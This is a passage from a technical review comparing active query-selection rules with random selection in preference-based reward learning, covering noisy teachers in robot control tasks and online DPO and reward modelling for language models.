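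Cheng and colleagues tested PEBBLE at higher error rates. On Walker-walk with 500 labels, its return was 749 with 10% of labels wrong, 490 with 20% and 230 with 30%. On Button-press with 10,000 labels, its success rates at the same error rates were 93%, 22% and 18%. Adding labels didn't reliably make up for the errors. Doubling the labels at the 20% error rate raised the Walker-walk return to 656, but Button-press success only to 26%.

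The mistaken teacher gives every selection rule about the same share of wrong labels, so it is a poor test of the worry about uncertainty sampling. The tie-giving teacher is a better test.

### Ties on Quadruped

With the teacher that gives ties and 2,000 queries on Quadruped, uncertainty sampling drew more ties than the other selection rules but still led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries are informative enough to make up for yielding fewer clear preferences. This is good evidence that close pairs are still useful to query.

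But it only covers a teacher who recognises a tie. Suppose the reward model gives one segment a 0.9 chance of winning when the two are equal. A tie label gives the loss a slope of 0.4, which pulls the prediction towards 0.5. A teacher who has to choose picks at random, so the slope is −0.1 if they pick the segment the model favours and 0.9 if they pick the other. The average is still 0.4, but with few labels the model may fit each random choice as if it were a real preference.

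Ties and skips even beat perfect labels on Quadruped. Cheng and colleagues later found much the same in a separate set of PEBBLE runs, five per teacher, all with disagreement sampling:

| Task | Perfect | Tie-giving | Skipping | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (return) | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Quadruped-walk (return) | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Hammer (success) | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

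Ties and skips helped on all three tasks, although the gaps on Quadruped-walk and Hammer are smaller than the largest standard deviations. One likely reason is that a perfect teacher picks a winner even when the difference is trivial, and the standard loss then trains the model to exaggerate that difference. Whatever the reason, an interface that lets people declare a tie seems safer than one that forces a choice.

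### Choosing pairs that are easier to judge

Mu and colleagues argue that disagreement sampling tends to select pairs of segments with similar true returns. They assume that each reward model estimates a segment's return with random error, and that this error has the same spread for every segment. The models' predicted preferences then vary more when the true returns are closer. When the returns are far apart, the predicted probabilities are all near 0 or all near 1, so they differ little.

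The assumption of equal spread is strong because it rules out behaviour that the models have learned less well than the rest, which is the behaviour disagreement sampling is meant to find.

Their method, S-EPOA, rates each pair by

$$I = \big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\big(1 + \mathrm{Var}(P)\big),$$

where $R(z)$ is the predicted return of the skill that produced a segment, and the program rescales both terms to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but equally good skills scores $1 \times 2 = 2$. A pair that rates 0.6 on both counts scores $1.6 \times 1.6 = 2.56$, so S-EPOA prefers it.

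The scripted teacher in these experiments, which tossed a coin on close pairs, could tell apart the following shares of the selected pairs:

| Task | Disagreement sampling | Skill-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 33% | 48% |
| Walker-run | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped-walk | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped-run | 25% | 29% |

The teacher labels close pairs by coin toss and gets half of them wrong, so on Walker-run about 38% of labels were wrong under disagreement sampling and 27% under the skill-based rule. The table has no figures for uniform sampling, so it doesn't show whether disagreement sampling picks more close pairs than chance would.

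Label accuracy also can't explain much of the skill-based rule's gain on Quadruped-run, where Mu and colleagues did their ablation. The rule clearly helped there, although the share of wrong labels fell only from about 37% to 36%. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods from a perfect teacher. Much of its overall lead may come from exploration, since it pretrained for 500,000 to 1 million steps and PEBBLE for 9,000. With 500 queries, S-EPOA reached a return of 444, about the same as SURF with 1,000 (438), but SURF's results varied by almost 100 between runs.

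### Filtering out wrong labels

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, filters the teacher's answers without changing the query selection rule. For each label it computes $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the teacher's answer. It keeps the label if this value is below a moving threshold, reverses it if the value is above 6.9 ($P$ less than 0.001), and ignores it otherwise.

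The threshold starts loose and tightens during training. It settled at 0.97 on Walker-walk and 0.71 on Button-press, which correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49. By then, RIME was training almost entirely on answers that were already plausible under the model.

Even when a query exposes one of the model's mistakes, such a filter can preserve the mistake by discarding or reversing the teacher's correction. In the earlier example, a reward model wrongly gave a leaning walker a 0.995 chance of beating an upright one. A correct answer from the teacher would have a loss of $-\ln 0.005 = 5.3$, so late in training RIME would discard it. If the model's confidence were 0.9995, the loss would be 7.6 and RIME would reverse the correct answer.

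On average, though, filtering combined with the warm start worked well. The table gives averages over five error rates from 10% to 30%, with ten runs each and disagreement sampling in every method:

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (return) | 692 | 211 | 584 | 838 |
| Cheetah-run (return) | 605 | 341 | 424 | 602 |
| Quadruped-walk (return) | 209 | 126 | 153 | 416 |
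| Button-press (success) | 50% | 43% | 27% | 86% |
| Sweep-into (success) | 19% | 16% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer (success) | 26% | 11% | 12% | 42% |

With 20% or 30% of labels wrong, RIME beat PEBBLE with half as many labels in five of six comparisons. SURF and RUNE, which were both designed to save labels, did worse than plain PEBBLE on all six tasks. SURF's pseudo-labels can spread a teacher's errors to unlabelled pairs, and contradictory answers may keep RUNE's reward models disagreeing, so its bonus keeps drawing the agent back to the same behaviour. Savings measured with a perfect teacher may therefore disappear with an unreliable one, whether they come from label reuse or from exploration.

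### When the preferences themselves change

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, studied questions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They simulated 50 people per setting, asked each between 5 and 50 questions, and compared random questions with two active rules. One rule picked the question closest to the current model's decision boundary, and the other picked the question with the greatest expected information gain. A program can generate any pair of patients, so the pool of questions is complete and the comparison isolates the effect of query selection.

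The result depended on where the noise came from. Noise in the final comparison mostly affects close pairs. With this kind of noise, the information-gain rule still beat random questions, even at high noise levels, but the boundary rule lost its advantage as the noise grew. When a person's feature weights varied from question to question, both active rules generally did no better than random questions.

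The reason may be how the noise scales with the difference between patients. Let $z$ be the difference between two patients' features, and let each weight in $w$ vary with standard deviation $s$. The difference in value is $w^\top z$ and its noise is $s\|z\|$, so doubling $z$ doubles both. If the noise has a fixed size, a selection rule can get clearer answers by choosing patients who differ more, but this doesn't help when the noise comes from unstable weights.

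Keswani and colleagues also had the simulated people change their minds partway through. With five features, the information-gain rule usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active rules often did as badly as random questions or worse, because their later questions were based on outdated answers. The active rules also lost most of their advantage when the simulated people relied heavily on information that the program didn't have.

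Real people sometimes answer the same question differently. In a kidney-allocation study that Keswani and colleagues cite, participants departed from their own majority choice 10–18% of the time on some repeated questions. We can't tell from these rates which kind of noise caused the inconsistency.

### Experiments with people

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares selection rules most directly. On crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random queries.

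Their results with scripted labels, 5–15% of them wrong, were more favourable to selection. Each run had a fixed pool of 150,000 pairs, 8 starting labels and 60 further queries. They compared an ensemble of five networks with their own method, which tracks the uncertainty of one network using a Kalman filter, a standard way to update an estimate after each noisy measurement. Their reported differences imply the following scores for predicting unseen labels, relative to the ensemble with random queries:

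| Reward model | Random queries | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0 | 0.12 |
| Kalman filter | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Selection helped the ensemble a lot, but the Kalman filter gained more from random queries than the ensemble did from selected ones. Adding selection to the Kalman filter improved its result by only 0.01, which wasn't statistically significant over 12 runs. With disagreement or entropy sampling, the filter did no better than with random queries. Label reuse and selection are close substitutes here, as in some of the image experiments.

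Other human studies are very small and mostly compare whole methods. Mu and colleagues labelled the clips themselves, answering 60 queries for each size of reward difference, and their labels matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. They then compared S-EPOA with three other methods, using 20 labels per run and three runs each, and found its queries easier to judge. *CLARIFY* (2025) reports a similar advantage over Shin and colleagues' offline method on Walker-walk, with 100 labels per run and three runs. Both studies support the idea that people make more mistakes on close pairs, but neither isolates the effect of the selection rule on the final policy.

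Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 100 labels each. Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. RIME had failed on Cheetah-run with random errors at about that rate. The tasks differ, but human errors may be less harmful than random ones because more of them involve pairs whose ranking hardly matters.

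Some answers counted as errors may reflect real preferences. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true return displayed above each one. In some comparisons, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A filter that removes such answers would remove the information the designer wanted from people.

### Whether a wider pool helps an unreliable teacher

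If the teacher makes fewer errors when the gap between two segments is larger, a wider pool can make its labels more accurate. Suppose every pair in the pool has a gap of about 0.2, and the teacher mislabels 45% of them. Exploration then adds an equal number of segments that are better by about 3. Half of all random pairs now contain one old and one new segment, so the overall error rate falls to about 25% with the same selection rule. If the new segments differed from the old ones only in arm swing, the gaps would not grow and the error rate would stay at 45%.

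In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge such gaps. Five participants watched 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and chose the video in which the robot was closer to a reference posture, or answered that they couldn't decide. They couldn't decide on about 60% of the pairs with the smallest differences, but always chose correctly when the differences were largest.

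*DAPPER* trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compares it with earlier policies. During training, 60% of the new policy's reward comes from being easy for the teacher to distinguish from those policies. The selection rule also favours distinguishable pairs, but at the published setting it makes one earlier policy at most 0.1% more likely to be chosen than another. The queries are therefore nearly random, and the gains come almost entirely from the pool they are drawn from.

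In tests with a scripted teacher that couldn't decide on close pairs, removing the reward for distinctness more than tripled the number of queries needed at the strictest threshold. Methods that trained a single policy didn't reach the target within 2,000 queries. When the teacher could distinguish almost every pair, the multi-policy method still beat a single-policy baseline, but by a smaller margin. This is strong evidence that coverage matters more when the teacher is less discerning, though the teacher in these tests only declined to answer and never answered wrongly. The method also requires a lot of simulation, since each new policy takes about 4.9 million simulated steps and supplies ten queries.

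If errors are unrelated to the gap, a wider pool can hurt. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong at random, and 100 labels are split evenly among four separate questions about behaviour. Each question gets 25 answers, and the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. If a wider pool increases the number of questions to 20, each gets five answers and the majority is wrong 16% of the time. A reward model that generalises between questions would do better than this, but it would still have more questions to learn and fewer labels per question to outvote errors. Concentrating queries on behaviour relevant to the task, or repeating some of them, then becomes more valuable as the pool grows.

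## Tests with language models

A pretrained language model can give many coherent and varied responses to a prompt before anyone labels a pair, whereas an untrained walker can show a teacher little except falls. Sampling more responses enlarges the candidate pool and takes computing time but no labels. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and 100 responses make 4,950. A selection rule can choose the prompts, the pairs of responses or both.

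A rich pool could make query selection either less or more valuable. If most pairs are informative, choosing pairs at random is good enough. If useful comparisons are rare among thousands of possible pairs, a good selection rule could save many labels. Experiments with language models have produced results of both kinds.

### Online direct preference optimization

For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ with the loss

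$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with each response's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in place of a reward model's score. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.14, the predicted probability of the label is 0.53, and the loss is 0.63.

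Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of labelled pairs. In online DPO, the current model writes new responses at every step, a judge labels some of the pairs, and the model trains on those labels. The pool of candidate pairs therefore changes as the model changes.

### Random pairs against an active rule

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with an active selection rule in online DPO. The experiments used four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training data came from three datasets of 10,000 examples each, on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Both selection rules had the same prompts, starting model and label budget, and each version ran three times.

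The active rule has two stages:

1. It ranks prompts by the entropy of the model's responses and keeps the highest-ranked ones.
2. Among the pairs of responses to those prompts, it picks those with the largest difference in implicit reward.

The judges were DeBERTa, a deliberately weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, one trained for safety; and models from the GPT-5 family. The judge determined both the training labels and the win rate, which is how often it preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the model's general ability.

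Random pairs led to a higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, model and judge, including all six with GPT-5 judges. These seven combinations show how much the results varied:

| Data | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in ability, random | Change in ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
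| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

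The active rule also took about 20 times as long as random pairs, with one cycle of querying and updating taking 181 seconds on a single GPU instead of 9. The rule showed no consistent benefit in these experiments to justify the extra time, though three more minutes per cycle could be worthwhile if they saved many expensive human labels.

The main exception was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness data. With Beaver or DeBERTa as the judge, random pairs sometimes led to a collapse in general ability, but the active rule did not. The evidence comes from very few runs. With Beaver, the mean change with random pairs was −9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, roughly what two unchanged runs and one 29-point loss would produce.

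The active rule also did not prevent collapses in general. On the instruction data, average ability fell by more than 9 points in three settings under each rule. Across all 27 settings, drops this large occurred six times with random pairs and three times with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that the active rule may reduce variance in fragile settings. These counts fit that suggestion, but more runs are needed to confirm it.

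The collapses also show that a high win rate can be misleading. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the average response fell from 206 characters to zero, yet the win rate rose above 70%. The results with GPT-5 judges are more trustworthy because no model collapsed under them. On the harmlessness data, random pairs led to higher win rates with these judges, but the active rule preserved general ability slightly better for all three models.

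### Whether the rich pool explains the result

Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are so varied and relevant that random pairs provide a strong training signal. This is plausible, but they did not vary the pool of candidate responses. Testing it would require keeping the number of labels fixed and checking whether the active rule becomes more useful as the pool gets smaller or less varied.

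The rule itself is another possible explanation. A request for a poem has many good answers, so the model's responses have high entropy even if it has learned people's preferences exactly. The published entropy estimate also sums log-probabilities over each response without dividing by its length, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers.

The second stage selects the pairs about which the model is most confident, as measured by implicit reward. If the judge agrees with the model, training on those pairs changes the model least. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the second stage can't distinguish between pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this rule, but weaker evidence against selection in general. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule and that others, such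 as those based on diversity, might behave differently.

### Tenfold savings from a fixed response generator

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports a large benefit from selection. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule picked two of them for comparison. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the preference labels in place of a human. These labels trained a separate reward model but did not change Gemini Nano, so every rule drew from the same distribution of responses throughout.

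The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one reward model at random from an ensemble of ten and takes the response that model scores highest, then repeats the process to get a second response. If the two responses are the same, it redraws. The teacher therefore compares responses that each have some chance of being the best.

In the performance test, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the simulated teacher compared each pick with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

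This test suits the rule well because success depends on ranking the best responses correctly, and a random pair from 100 responses contains two of the top five only 0.2% of the time. The useful comparisons exist but are rare, as in the walker example with few uprightness pairs.

Disagreement sampling did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses that earlier feedback had already shown to be poor, and whose exact rewards therefore no longer mattered.

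The tenfold saving might have been smaller if the program had kept every label. It trained on only the latest 3,200, so by the time random sampling had used 30,000 labels, the program had discarded nearly 90% of them. Double Thompson sampling, at 3,000 labels, could still train on all the labels it had collected.

### Selection from an improving model

A later study from the same research group updates the language model as labels arrive. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, again with a simulated teacher. Three of their methods are most relevant here:

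| | Offline | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | starting model | current model | current model |
| Pair sent to the teacher | random | random pair from 16 | pair with most disagreement from 16 |
| Updates | after all labels arrive | after every 64 labels | after every 64 labels |

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's performance at 200,000. This saving can't be attributed to query selection alone, because the two methods also differ in the responses they use and in how they train the language model. Both the online and information-directed methods use the reward model to rank extra, unlabelled responses, then train the language model on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. They also add a small positive constant to the training signal; performance eventually collapsed without it. The saving therefore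 also reflects a changing pool of responses, label reuse and better policy learning.

The comparison between the online and information-directed methods isolates the effect of query selection much better. Both take 16 responses from the current model, and the main difference is which two the teacher sees. The information-directed method also replaces the reward model's linear output layer with small neural networks, but Asghari and colleagues report that such a network didn't improve the other methods. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each produce large gains. They published the results as curves without a table, so the size of each gain is less certain.

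Random pairs can waste labels even when the model's responses are fluent. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so comparing them would give the reward model almost no information about the right answer. The pair with the most disagreement is "positive" and "Neutral."

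Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving at 1 million labels. This is an extrapolation from fitted curves of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. A thousandfold saving means that the offline method would need 1 billion labels, 5,000 times as many as it used in the experiment. Small errors in the fitted exponents could change that prediction greatly, so the measured tenfold saving is much better evidence.

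### Choosing from existing human labels

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested query selection with real human labels. Their pool contained about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, all labelled in advance. Each selection rule only chose which labels to reveal, so no rule could change the pool.

Their method, BAL-PM, picks the comparison with the highest value of

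$$\hat U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, e(x).$$

The first term is the expected information gain, estimated from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. The second, $e(x)$, favours prompts unlike those already selected, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) is 0.01. BAL-PM measures the distance between prompts using the language model's internal representation. PEBBLE's pretraining estimates entropy in much the same way, but BAL-PM uses the estimate to select comparisons rather than to generate behaviour.

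The similarity penalty changes after each selection, even within a batch. With the published settings, the first selected neighbour of a prompt lowers that prompt's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by about 0.003. The uncertainty estimates change only after all 320 labels in the batch have arrived.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human choices equally well on unseen Reddit summaries. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training pool, it needed 68% fewer. The saving on Reddit was similar with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters, which is some evidence that selection remains useful with stronger pretrained models.

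Selecting by information gain alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit data. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or between six and seven comparisons per prompt, and a typical batch selected this way contained many repeats. BAL-PM performed worse when Melo and colleagues removed either of its terms. It also performed much worse when they replaced information gain with the total uncertainty of the prediction, the measure used in entropy sampling, probably because human labellers often disagree about such summaries.

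These results are the opposite of those in *B-Pref*, where hybrids of uncertainty and coverage did worse than uncertainty alone. Distances between a language model's representations probably capture similarity better than distances between raw robot states, and the diversity term could avoid selecting the same prompts repeatedly. But Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted human choices, so the study doesn't show how many labels the method would save when training a language model.

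Ji, He and Gu (2024) tested trained language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. Their active version of DPO matched ordinary DPO with about half as many labels. Selection explains that saving only to the extent that training on a random half of the labels would have given worse results.

### Varying the pool at a fixed number of labels

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) varied both the selection rule and the pool of responses, though not in every combination. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each responded to the same set of about 60,000 prompts. A selection rule picked two responses per prompt, and a large language model judged which was better. Melikidze and colleagues then used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

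Several rules used an ensemble to predict rewards. Their main new rule reverses half of double Thompson sampling. It takes the favourite response of one randomly drawn reward model and the least favourite of another, so the pair should differ greatly in quality. The table gives the judge's average scores for the selected responses, from 1 to 5, and the gains over the starting model on standard tests, where a perfect score is 1:

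| Selection rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Same two models every time | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

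Reversed Thompson sampling produced a better language model with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random pairs did with 60,000, so it needed at most a sixth as many labels. Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in the earlier Gemini experiments, did worse than random pairs here. It selected two strong responses, which helps find the best response but gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

To test the pool, Melikidze and colleagues kept reversed Thompson sampling and one pair per prompt, but restricted which models supplied the responses. The last row, from the main experiment, shows random pairs from the full pool:

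| Source of responses | Selection rule | Gain, language model |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | reversed Thompson sampling | 0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | reversed Thompson sampling | 0.090 |
| 15 smallest | reversed Thompson sampling | 0.073 |
| 15 largest | reversed Thompson sampling | 0.017 |
| All 30 models | random | 0.046 |

Which models were in the pool mattered about as much as the selection rule. Restricting the pool to the 15 largest models removed most of the gain, and the better rule did worse on that pool than random selection did on all 30 models. The number of models mattered less than their range of sizes, since ten models of very different sizes did better than the 15 largest or the 15 smallest.

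The experiment didn't include random pairs from the 15 largest models, so it can't show how much the value of selection depends on the pool. It is also unclear what kind of diversity the pool lacked. The largest models come from several developers and may write quite differently, but most of their responses are good. The pool probably lacked weak responses to contrast with the strong ones, rather than varied content.

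*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) offers a different explanation for the benefit of contrast. It finds that the quality of the preferred response matters most, and that greater contrast helps mainly by raising that quality. The scores in *ActiveUltraFeedback* don't fit this explanation well. Double Thompson sampling's preferred responses scored higher than those of reversed Thompson sampling, yet its gain was less than a fifth as large. However, the judge's scores are close to their maximum of 5, so they may not reflect real differences among the best responses.

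Pairs from the same two models gave the best language model but the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity. But this method also always labels the larger model's response as better without asking the judge, so wrong labels could be part of the reason.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in all the main respects that could affect the value of selection:

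| Study | Source of responses | Successful or tested rule | What the labels train | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | fixed model | double Thompson sampling | reward model | about tenfold saving |
| Asghari and colleagues | current model | disagreement | reward model, then language model | better, size uncertain |
| Melo and colleagues | fixed dataset | information gain and prompt diversity | reward model | 33% or 68% fewer labels |
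| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 fixed models | large difference in quality | language model, by DPO | at least sixfold saving |
| Oh and colleagues | current model | high entropy, then large implicit difference | language model, by online DPO | no consistent gain |

The source of the responses probably explains part of the disagreement. With a fixed generator, random pairs still contain mostly average responses, however much the reward model learns. A model that improves during training produces better responses, so random pairs become more relevant even without selection. But Asghari and colleagues also drew responses from the current model and still found that selection helped, so this practice is not enough on its own to explain the negative result.

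The selection rule and the learner are stronger candidates. Asghari and colleagues measured disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, whereas Oh and colleagues used the entropy of the text and had no separate reward model. The learner also mattered in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Reversed Thompson sampling beat random pairs by 0.081 with DPO, but by only 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, two related training methods. SimPO with random pairs scored 0.166, higher than the 0.127 for DPO with reversed Thompson sampling, mainly because of one test in which a language model judges the responses.

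The measure of success can change which selection rule looks best. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, selecting the most uncertain pairs gave a slightly better reward model than random pairs but a worse language model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends querying near-ties rather than pairs that differ greatly in quality, because its goal is to rank every pair correctly. It reports that this produces more accurate reward models than existing selection methods do, and better results when the reward model picks the best of several responses. Those tests don't show whether near-ties would be good training data for DPO.
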